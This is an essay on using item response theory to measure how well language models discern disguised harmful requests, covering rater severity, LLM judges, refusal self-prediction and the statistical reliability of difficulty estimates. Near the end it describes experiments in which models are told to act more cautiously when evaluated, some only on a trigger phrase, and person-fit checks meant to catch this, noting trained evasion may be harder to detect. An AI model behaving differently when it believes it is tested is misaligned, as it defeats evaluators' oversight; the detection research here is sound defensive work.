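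For a yes-or-no question with τ = 0, the chance of a "yes" is σ(θ − δ − α). If θ − δ is 1, a rater with severity α = −1 says yes 88% of the time, and a rater with α = 1 says yes 50% of the time. The model attributes that difference to the raters, so a comment's score shouldn't depend on who rated it.

Like any IRT fit, this requires overlap in the comments that raters score. Each rater received 20 comments from the main pool, where each comment was meant to get four ratings, and six from a shared reference set. The reference comments received 500 to 1,200 ratings each and linked all the raters into one network.

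Kennedy and colleagues had predicted which questions would be hardest to endorse, and the estimates matched their predictions. Difficulty rose from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 0.61 for dehumanization, 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide. Most benchmark fits lack this kind of outside evidence about what difficulty means. The evidence for finer distinctions was weaker. Reference comments chosen to illustrate hostility scored about the same as those chosen to illustrate dehumanization, and the scores for violence and genocide comments were also close.

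The model requires raters to apply their own standards consistently, even if they disagree with one another. Kennedy and colleagues checked consistency with infit, a statistic that compares how erratic a rater's answers are with how erratic the model predicts they will be. A value of 1 means the two match. They removed raters above 1.9, whose answers were close to noise, and raters below 0.37, who may have favored certain answers. They also removed anyone who found an identity group targeted in fewer than 20% of comments, when the expected share was about 70%. These rules excluded 24% of the raters. Further checks, including speed and location, left 7,619. One of those checks removed raters with extreme severity, so it would exclude a very lenient rater even if that rater was perfectly consistent.

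### Why a lenient rater can still be discerning

The faceted Rasch model gives each rater only a threshold, and assumes that all raters separate hateful from harmless texts equally sharply. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a family of generalized models that drop this assumption and let raters differ in consistency as well. A simple version for yes-or-no questions multiplies the whole expression by a consistency parameter r:

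P(yes) = σ(r(θ − δ − α)).

The table applies this formula to three invented raters, who judge a harmful text with θ − δ = 1 and a harmless one with θ − δ = −1.

| Rater | Severity α | Consistency r | Calls the harmful text harmful | Calls the harmless text harmful | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 2 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% | 2 |
| Erratic | 0 | 0.25 | 56% | 44% | 0.5 |

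The lenient rater catches fewer harmful texts than the erratic one but separates the two texts four times as well. The gap in the last column corresponds to d′, and severity does not affect it. An estimate of discernment therefore has to be based on consistency, fit or agreement with a reference.

Fit has a serious weakness when the harm is hidden, because the raters' own answers determine θ. If nine raters in ten miss the purpose of a well-disguised request, the request gets a low harmfulness score, the nine fit the model well, and the one who saw the purpose looks erratic. If this happened often enough, a rule that drops raters for poor infit would remove the most discerning rater.

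Scoring raters by their agreement with a reference avoids that problem if the reference comes from someone who knows the purpose. But simple agreement also depends on how severe a rater is. With equal numbers of the two texts, the moderate rater is right 73% of the time and the lenient one 69%, although they are equally good at telling the texts apart.

Without a reference answer, a Rasch fit measures only the rater's threshold. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, fitted the Rasch model to 857 American adults' judgments of 56 contested posts about eight social groups. They assumed that no answer was correct, so they interpreted "ability" as a person's tendency to see hate speech and "difficulty" as how controversial a post was. This tendency varied with the group a post was about. People applied about 3% more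 hate speech labels for each additional point they gave the group for competence on an eight-point scale.

### Language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked language models Kennedy and colleagues' ten questions. They kept the comment scores and question difficulties from the human data and estimated each model's severity from its answers about 70 reference comments. All nine main models had lower severity than the median person, so they flagged hatefulness more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people, with a severity of −0.18. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, so its odds of picking the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about 2.1 times those of a rater at zero.

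In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for flagging comments (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index). A higher threshold isn't evidence that a model is better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

A model's severity also depends on how the questions are asked. Reversing their order made most of the nine models flag content less readily, although the effect was statistically significant only in the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, reversing the order cut the odds of a more hateful rating by 46%. Asking each question separately changed MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

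The models departed from the faceted Rasch model in two ways. First, their severity varied by question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 65% of people said that a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the most extreme questions literally while applying the hate speech label broadly.

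Second, the answer steps for those three extreme questions were out of order. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" could take less evidence than the step before it, so the five answers didn't work as a scale.

High agreement does not rule out such problems. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the level expected by chance. The models reached 0.76 on the violence question even though its answer steps were disordered. On the hate speech question they reached 0.86, compared with 0.66 among people, but their average agreement with the median person, on a similar measure, was only 0.70. The models therefore seem to share rating tendencies that people don't have, so a panel of models could agree on a wrong answer.

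The study's best sign of discernment is how the models ordered the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the nine models' answers alone, and it ranked 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. Rating every comment more harshly or leniently by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking. But the correlation is for the nine models combined, and the comments weren't selected for hidden intent.

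Large differences in severity also appear in judgments unrelated to harm. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 models that graded student essays and found that their severities spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On a second set of essays, the models' spread was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

### Whether a stated judgment predicts conduct

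A rating is useful for the proposal only if it is related to what the model does when it receives the request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tests a related question, whether models can predict their own refusals. Four models each predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten topics, and each came in three wordings. The last three columns below show how often the predictions were right.

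| Model | d′ | c | All requests | Requests the model almost always answered | Requests the model usually answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% |

Stated judgments predicted conduct well on clear cases and much less well on requests that a model sometimes refused. Part of that drop comes from how the requests were sorted, since a request counts as sometimes refused only if the model refused some of its three wordings and not others. Using three wordings may also explain why almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, because three responses can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The study treats that gap as a sign that models are rarely ambivalent.

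Llama's d′ is close to the Claude models', but Llama often predicted refusals that didn't happen. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same bias to a lesser degree, wrongly predicting 60 refusals and failing to predict only three. Its errors were most common at the fourth of five harm levels, "likely harmful", where 20.7% of its predictions were wrong. The models' own harm ratings were the best predictor of errors, although the correlation was weak (0.27).

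This pattern could mean that models recognize harm and help anyway, as in the execution failures that Uppaal and colleagues found, or that the question itself prompted suspicion. Measured accuracy also depends on whether partial refusals count as refusals, as they do in the main analysis. Counting only full refusals lowers GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%.

All of these figures measure how well a model predicts whether it will later refuse a request, not how well it discerns the request's purpose. A model that missed every hidden purpose, helped every time and predicted that it would help would make no errors. An evaluator could get closer to measuring discernment by comparing the stated harm ratings with the purposes of requests where those are known.

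### Who decides the true intent

The writer of a test request can decide its purpose in advance, as Uppaal and colleagues did for their matched requests. The four people who checked the intent labels agreed almost completely, at 0.95 to 1.00 on a chance-corrected measure. But they could see the labels, and the requests had already passed an automated intent check, so their agreement doesn't show that readers could work out a disguised purpose for themselves.

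Readers agree less when they have to infer the purpose. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected requests that were difficult for an automated classifier to label. Six students described each sender's intent in one sentence, using only the text, and rated the request's harmfulness. When the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful, Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.55. The students could reject requests as too ambiguous to judge. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of the annotations, most of which the students had flagged as too ambiguous. Agreement on the full set would probably have been lower.

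The students' labels differed from the source dataset's on 27.5% of the requests. The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial requests, compared with 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues think the automated labeling missed disguised harm more often than people did. In support of this, a classifier trained with the new labels scored slightly better on other data (0.811 instead of 0.800 on F1, a measure of accuracy). Adding the written intents raised the score to 0.822.

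Labeling a request as harmful is somewhat different from labeling its intent, however. One student rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back as completely harmful. The sender's purpose is obvious, so a rater only has to decide whether it counts as harm.

Experts also find intent harder to judge than other properties of a text. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) describes work with professional fact-checkers on 1,600 news articles. Two annotators agreed 85% of the time about whether an article was disinformation, but 65% of the time about which of five malicious aims it served. An article could have several aims, which gave them more ways to disagree. Later rounds of discussion raised agreement above 95%, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't establish what the articles'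 writers wanted.

Language models used as judges can also disagree widely. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to sort requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. For 300 requests about regulated advice and automated decisions, Gemma labeled 13% safe and Llama 81%. This gap could reflect different thresholds or real disagreement about which requests are risky. When the same models assessed responses to these requests in English, pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04. Much of this disagreement could come from a difference in severity, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which is in five of the 15 pairs, labeled most of the responses unsafe and the other judges mostly didn't.

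### What disagreement does to an obscurity estimate

The text of some requests contains no clue to their purpose. A worried parent and a stalker might send the same question about locating a phone. A model that sees only the question can't tell the two senders apart, so its d′ is zero however discerning it is. In the equation d′ = 2(θ − b), b would then have to equal θ for every model, which is impossible if θ differs between models. Obscurity is therefore defined only for requests that contain some clue to their purpose. For the rest, the label can record what an informed reader should conclude from the text, but not what the sender wants.

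Disagreement among readers causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of informed readers would call a request harmful. A benchmark that takes its label from one reader has a 40% chance of labeling the request "harmless". Taking the majority of five readers only lowers that chance to 32%. If the label is "harmless", the request will look faulty rather than obscure, as any request with a reversed label does.

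If a different reader judged each response instead, a model that treats the request as harmful with probability P would pass with probability

0.6P + 0.4(1 − P) = 0.4 + 0.2P.

The pass rate would then range only from 40% to 60%, even between a model that never labels the request harmful and one that always does. An IRT fit would give the request a low item discrimination and a very uncertain b. If readers were evenly split, every model would pass half the time and the responses would carry no information about b.

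Evaluators can avoid some of this by keeping the individual ratings and fitting a faceted model to them. They could write a plain and a disguised version of each harmful request, so that the purpose is known, and have a panel rate how harmful each version appears. If the plain version scored 2 and the disguised one 0.5, after adjusting for the raters' severity, the disguise would have hidden 1.5 units of apparent harm from the panel. This would estimate obscurity to the panel without using refusals, but Sachdeva and Boudol's results suggest that people and language models can respond to different clues. A disguise that removed every clue would also lower the score, so someone who knows the purpose would have to check that the text still reveals it.

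## Simulations and checks of how far the estimates can be trusted

An evaluator has to estimate obscurity from the noisy responses of a limited number of language models, so the estimates would contain errors even if every reader agreed on each request's purpose and the IRT model were correct. Simulations can show how large these errors would be. The researcher chooses the true parameters, generates responses from them, and checks how closely a fit recovers them.

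### How many language models a fit needs

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues ran this test under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated responses from three IRT models, and compared four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood searches for the item parameters that make the observed responses most probable, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters. The other two, variational inference and a neural network estimator, are faster approximations.

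Classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable tools could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Safety data are likely to have both problems, since most models score near the top of many safety benchmarks.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with standard software. A popular program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to converge on four of six benchmarks, even though each had results from 2,211 models. All four had more than 1,000 questions. Qu and colleagues left a program based on variational inference out of the comparison on real data because it was so inaccurate in simulations. They say that classical methods are very sensitive to questions that nearly every model passes or fails,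 and a set of disguised requests could contain many such questions.

For human tests, Setti and Feuerstahler's *Bayesian Model Averaging of (a)symmetric IRT Models in Small Samples* gives rough minimums of 100 test-takers for the Rasch model, 200 for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for models with three or four parameters per item. None of the safety fits described earlier used as many as 200 language models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues fitted a four-parameter model to 12 language models, far fewer than the suggested 1,000, and gave no margins of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) has since added margins of error to their method.

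In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a two-parameter fit to a small group of 15 models never converged, even with a penalty that kept item discrimination within a normal range. Ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2, whereas most values usually lie between −3 and 3. The models' ranking was still almost right, with a rank correlation of 0.986, so an accurate ranking is not evidence that the difficulty estimates are usable.

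Difficulty estimates can be very stable when there are enough models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses results from 1,000 models on 14,042 questions. Separate fits to two random halves of the models gave difficulties that correlated at 0.992.

If N models of known ability each respond once, the standard error of b in the Rasch model (roughly, the typical size of the error) is at best about 2/√N, which is 0.5 for 16 models and 0.2 for 100. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the same 1/√N pattern in simulations of the two-parameter model, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

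Sending a request to the same model again is easier than finding another model, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that it doesn't create a new independent test-taker. For a rough calculation, suppose each model has quirks that move its log odds of passing a given request up or down by about 1 from θ − b. With R responses from each of N models, the variance of the estimated b is about (1 + 4/R)/N.

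| Models | Responses from each | Approximate standard error of b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 16 | Unlimited | 0.25 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.18 |

Ten responses from 16 models take as many queries as one response from 160 models, but the larger group's error is 40% smaller.

### Requests that seem to discriminate perfectly

Item discrimination (a) is harder to estimate than difficulty (b). Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two weaker ones fail a request that the two stronger ones pass. With b = 0, the two-parameter model gives this result a probability of 26% if a = 1, 77% if a = 4 and 99% if a = 10. Raising a always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. The data also barely constrain b, because a steep enough curve fits almost perfectly with b anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

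Such a split may be due to chance. If the true a is 1, it happens 26% of the time with these four models, but only about once in 700,000 times with ten models at each of the four abilities. A benchmark with many requests and few models will contain some chance splits, and an evaluator who selects the most discriminating requests will pick those first.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by repeatedly splitting their models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 AdvBench requests with the highest discrimination in one half kept 28% of that discrimination in the other, and the top 25 HarmBench requests kept 38%. These figures rose to 68% and 76% when the researchers added priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values.

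Priors improve this measure partly by construction. A prior strong enough to override the data would give every request the same discrimination in both halves, so the top 25 would keep 100% of theirs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, so this is probably not the main reason for the improvement. A correlation between the halves would be a better test because it would show whether the requests stayed in the same order.

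The roughly 170 models may be too few to support a separate discrimination estimate for each request. BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters heavily, was better for the Rasch model on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the other tests clearly rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination. But their four-parameter fits did show signs of having too many parameters for the data. Some fitted worse than the three-parameter versions. The four-parameter model includes the three-parameter model as a special case, so it can't fit worse if the software finds the best solution.

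### When noise looks like another dimension

A single response is a noisy measure of a model's chance of passing. In their multilingual safety study, Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that depended on one true ability, then looked for the pattern that accounted for the most variance. That pattern accounted for only 24% of the variance with one response per request, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

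Averaging explains most of this. If noise makes up 76% of the variance with one response, signal makes up the other 24%. Averaging ten responses divides the noise variance by ten, so the signal's share should rise to 24/(24 + 7.6), or 76%. The same calculation gives 90% for thirty responses.

An analyst who saw only the 24% might conclude that several abilities were at work. Formal tests can also find too many dimensions. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared their table of 134 models and 5,055 items with shuffled versions of it, the test allowed up to 22 dimensions. They treat this as an overcount, which is common when there are far fewer models than items. Collecting more responses per request can help distinguish noise from a real second ability, because averaging reduces only the noise.

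### Using probabilities instead of passes and fails

On multiple-choice questions, some language models reveal the probability they assign to each option, which contains more information than a single answer. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model uses these probabilities alongside ordinary passes and fails. A language model that gives the right option a probability of 0.7 counts as having passed 0.7 of the question. The fit finds the abilities and item parameters that minimize the sum, over all pairs of language model and question, of

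W log(1 + e^η) − Yη,

where η is the log odds of a pass under the two-parameter model, W is the number of responses, and Y is the total of whole and fractional passes.

One simulation started with 100 models scored as pass or fail. Adding 50 models scored with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 pass/fail models. But when the first 100 models were scored with probabilities, adding pass/fail models initially made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy pass/fail responses the same weight as precise probabilities.

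*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a much larger gain. In its simulation of the Rasch model, pass probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, while pass/fail results required at least 64 test-takers. This is possible only if the Rasch model holds almost exactly. In that case, knowing that a test-taker with ability θ = 1 has a pass probability of 0.73 is enough to determine that the item's difficulty b is 0. With real language models, any departure from the Rasch model by those two test-takers would distort the estimated difficulties.

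Results with real probabilities are less encouraging. *The Masked Advantage* reports that right-or-wrong scoring predicted held-out answers better than probabilities did, perhaps because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated. Takayama and Shimizu compared the two methods for 22 models on MMLU and found that right-or-wrong scoring tended to give higher ability estimates. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right option on every question scores 60% by probability, but 100% if it always gives its most probable answer.

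Refusals raise the same problem. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time when its output is sampled randomly may refuse it every time with the randomness turned off, so an evaluator shouldn't mix the two settings on one scale. Evaluators can also rarely read the probability of refusal directly from the model, because it can word a refusal in many ways and may reason at length first. In practice, they can instead sample repeated responses and use the share that are refusals.

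### Models from the same family

Standard errors usually assume independent test-takers, but many language models are versions of one another. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of family and size. Splitting them randomly puts closely related models in both halves, so the correlation of 0.992 between the halves' difficulty estimates shows that difficulties are stable for that leaderboard, but not that the same questions would be hard for a new developer's models.

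The 61 configurations in Zhang and colleagues' multilingual study are different settings of 16 models. Two settings of the same model differed in ability by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for settings of different models with similar rates of harmful help. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent test-takers as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total, m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With n = 61, m = 3.8 and the reported ρ of 0.997, this gives 16. If settings of one model also share its quirks on particular requests, treating all 61 as independent will produce standard errors about half as large as they should be.

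Zhang and colleagues also refitted their IRT model to the 16 models alone. No model moved more than one place in the ranking, but the ability estimates changed by 0.58 on average. A cutoff such as "obscurity above 2" therefore wouldn't carry over from one fit to another unless the evaluator linked the scales.

### Judge error and drift

A judge can agree closely with people and still distort the scale when failures are rare. GPT-5.2, the main judge used by Zhang and colleagues, agreed with two people on 93.2% and 96.6% of a sample of responses. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored some of the data, the rate of harmful help fell from 2.79% to 1.95% for a DeepSeek model and rose from 6.45% to 7.77% for GPT-4o mini. On the log-odds scale that IRT uses, the gap between the two models grew from 0.88 to 1.44.

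Judge error can affect estimates for individual requests too. Judges disagreed on 17.7% of the responses to the 100 translated requests with the largest request-specific effects (τ), compared with 9.8% for the rest. The correlation between disagreement and the size of τ was only about 0.10, so judge error explains little of the general pattern but may contribute to the extremes. A guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, HarmBench, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge is the reason. A judge that accepts some harmful responses creates a minimum pass rate, even though models don't pass such a test by guessing.

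Models can also change while keeping the same name. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same services again, a median of 2.8% of the scores changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, which uses a more sensitive judge. For one service, 33.6% of the TruthfulQA scores had changed after two months. The researchers expected only 2.0% to change from resampling, so the service's behavior had probably changed.

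Estimated difficulties can drift as new models are released. Once a disguise is widely known, developers may train their models to refuse requests that use it. The estimated difficulty of the disguise would then fall, even though it would still hide the purpose from an untrained reader as well as before. To detect this drift, an evaluator needs anchor requests whose difficulty has stayed the same.

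Finding anchors by statistical search is risky because the search can fail when most shifts in difficulty are in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues simulated their search for 40 anchors with half of the requests shifted. Only 4% of the selected anchors were wrong when the shifts were split equally between harder and easier. When all the shifted requests had become harder, 60% were wrong, compared with 50% for random selection. Disguises are meant to make requests harder to recognize, so most shifts in a study of obscurity would be in one direction. The evaluator would do better to choose anchors in advance, such as undisguised requests, and to keep some of them unpublished.

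Errors in the estimates also affect any later analysis that treats the estimates as exact. Perrett and Kanopka show that adjusting for an estimated trait removes only part of the true trait's influence. An evaluator who compared models' discernment after adjusting for estimated comprehension would therefore leave some of the effect of comprehension in the result. To correct this, Perrett and Kanopka estimate the trait and the effect of interest in a single fit.

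### Responses that are unlikely at a model's estimated ability

Person-fit statistics check whether one test-taker's responses fit the estimated IRT model. In the earlier example with three requests, the stronger model (θ = 1) has pass probabilities of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.18. It has a 64% chance (0.95 × 0.82 × 0.82) of passing the two easier requests and failing the hard one, but only a 0.7% chance of failing the easiest and passing the other two. Both patterns contain two passes and give the same ability estimate, but the second is suspicious. A common statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern, subtracts its expected value at the estimated ability, and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative value indicates an unlikely pattern.

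Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on 196 HarmBench requests by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. Some instructions applied to every request, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cutoff so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged | Share flagged |
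|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every request | 11 of 31 | 35% |

The l_z statistic detected 80% to 100% of the selective changes, depending on how the instruction was worded, but each figure comes from only 10 or 11 runs. These changes came from instructions rather than training, so a model trained to evade the check might be harder to detect.

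The low rate for uniform changes is expected, because lowering the refusal threshold on every request makes a model respond like an ordinary one with higher "ability". Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of the uniform changes, but the comparison requires an earlier estimate and doesn't show whether discernment or the threshold changed.

### Checks before calling difficulty obscurity

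A stable b could still be a stable measure of caution, so an evaluator should check what it means as well as how precise it is:

1. Simulate responses from the fitted parameters, with the same number of models and responses, and confirm that a new fit recovers b closely enough to distinguish the disguises being compared.
2. Refit on two halves of the models, keeping each family on one side, and confirm that the requests keep their order of difficulty.
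3. Rescore the responses with a second judge and compare the difficulty of each request, not just the overall pass rates.
4. Record task recovery, and confirm that differences in b remain when every model has understood the requests.
5. Add harmless twins, and confirm that a disguise with a higher b narrows the gap between refusals of the harmful and harmless versions instead of lowering both.
6. Hide the same purpose to several known degrees, and confirm that b rises in the same order for models that played no part in the original fit.
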